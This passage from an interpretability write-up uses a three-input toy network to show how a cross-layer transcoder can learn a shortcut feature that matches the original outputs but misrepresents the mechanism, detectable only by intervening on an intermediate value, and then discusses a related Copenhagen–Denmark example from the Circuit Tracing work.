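- ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is active only when all three inputs are 1. It writes 1 to both m and the output.
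- ReLU(a + b − c − 1) is active only when a and b are 1 and c is 0. It writes 1 to m.

This shortcut version gives the right m and the right output for all eight combinations of inputs, and never has more than one active feature. Its sparsity penalty is also lower. When all three inputs are 1, the faithful version is penalized for two active features and the shortcut for only one. The shortcut's feature has two equal outputs, which makes ‖W‖ larger by a factor of √2, but this raises its penalty by at most 41%.

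The shortcut, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), gives the same output as the original network for all inputs between 0 and 1, so comparing outputs on those inputs would not reveal it. Holding m at 0 would reveal it. When all three inputs are 1, this intervention changes the original network's output from 1 to 0, but the shortcut's output stays at 1 because it does not depend on m.

*Circuit Tracing* contains a possible example from a real language model. The prompt was an analogy between capitals and countries, in which Copenhagen should lead to Denmark. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, but the cross-layer transcoder's graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the chain exists in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism. Suppressing the intermediate features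 in the language model and measuring the effect on its answer would help to show which graph is right.
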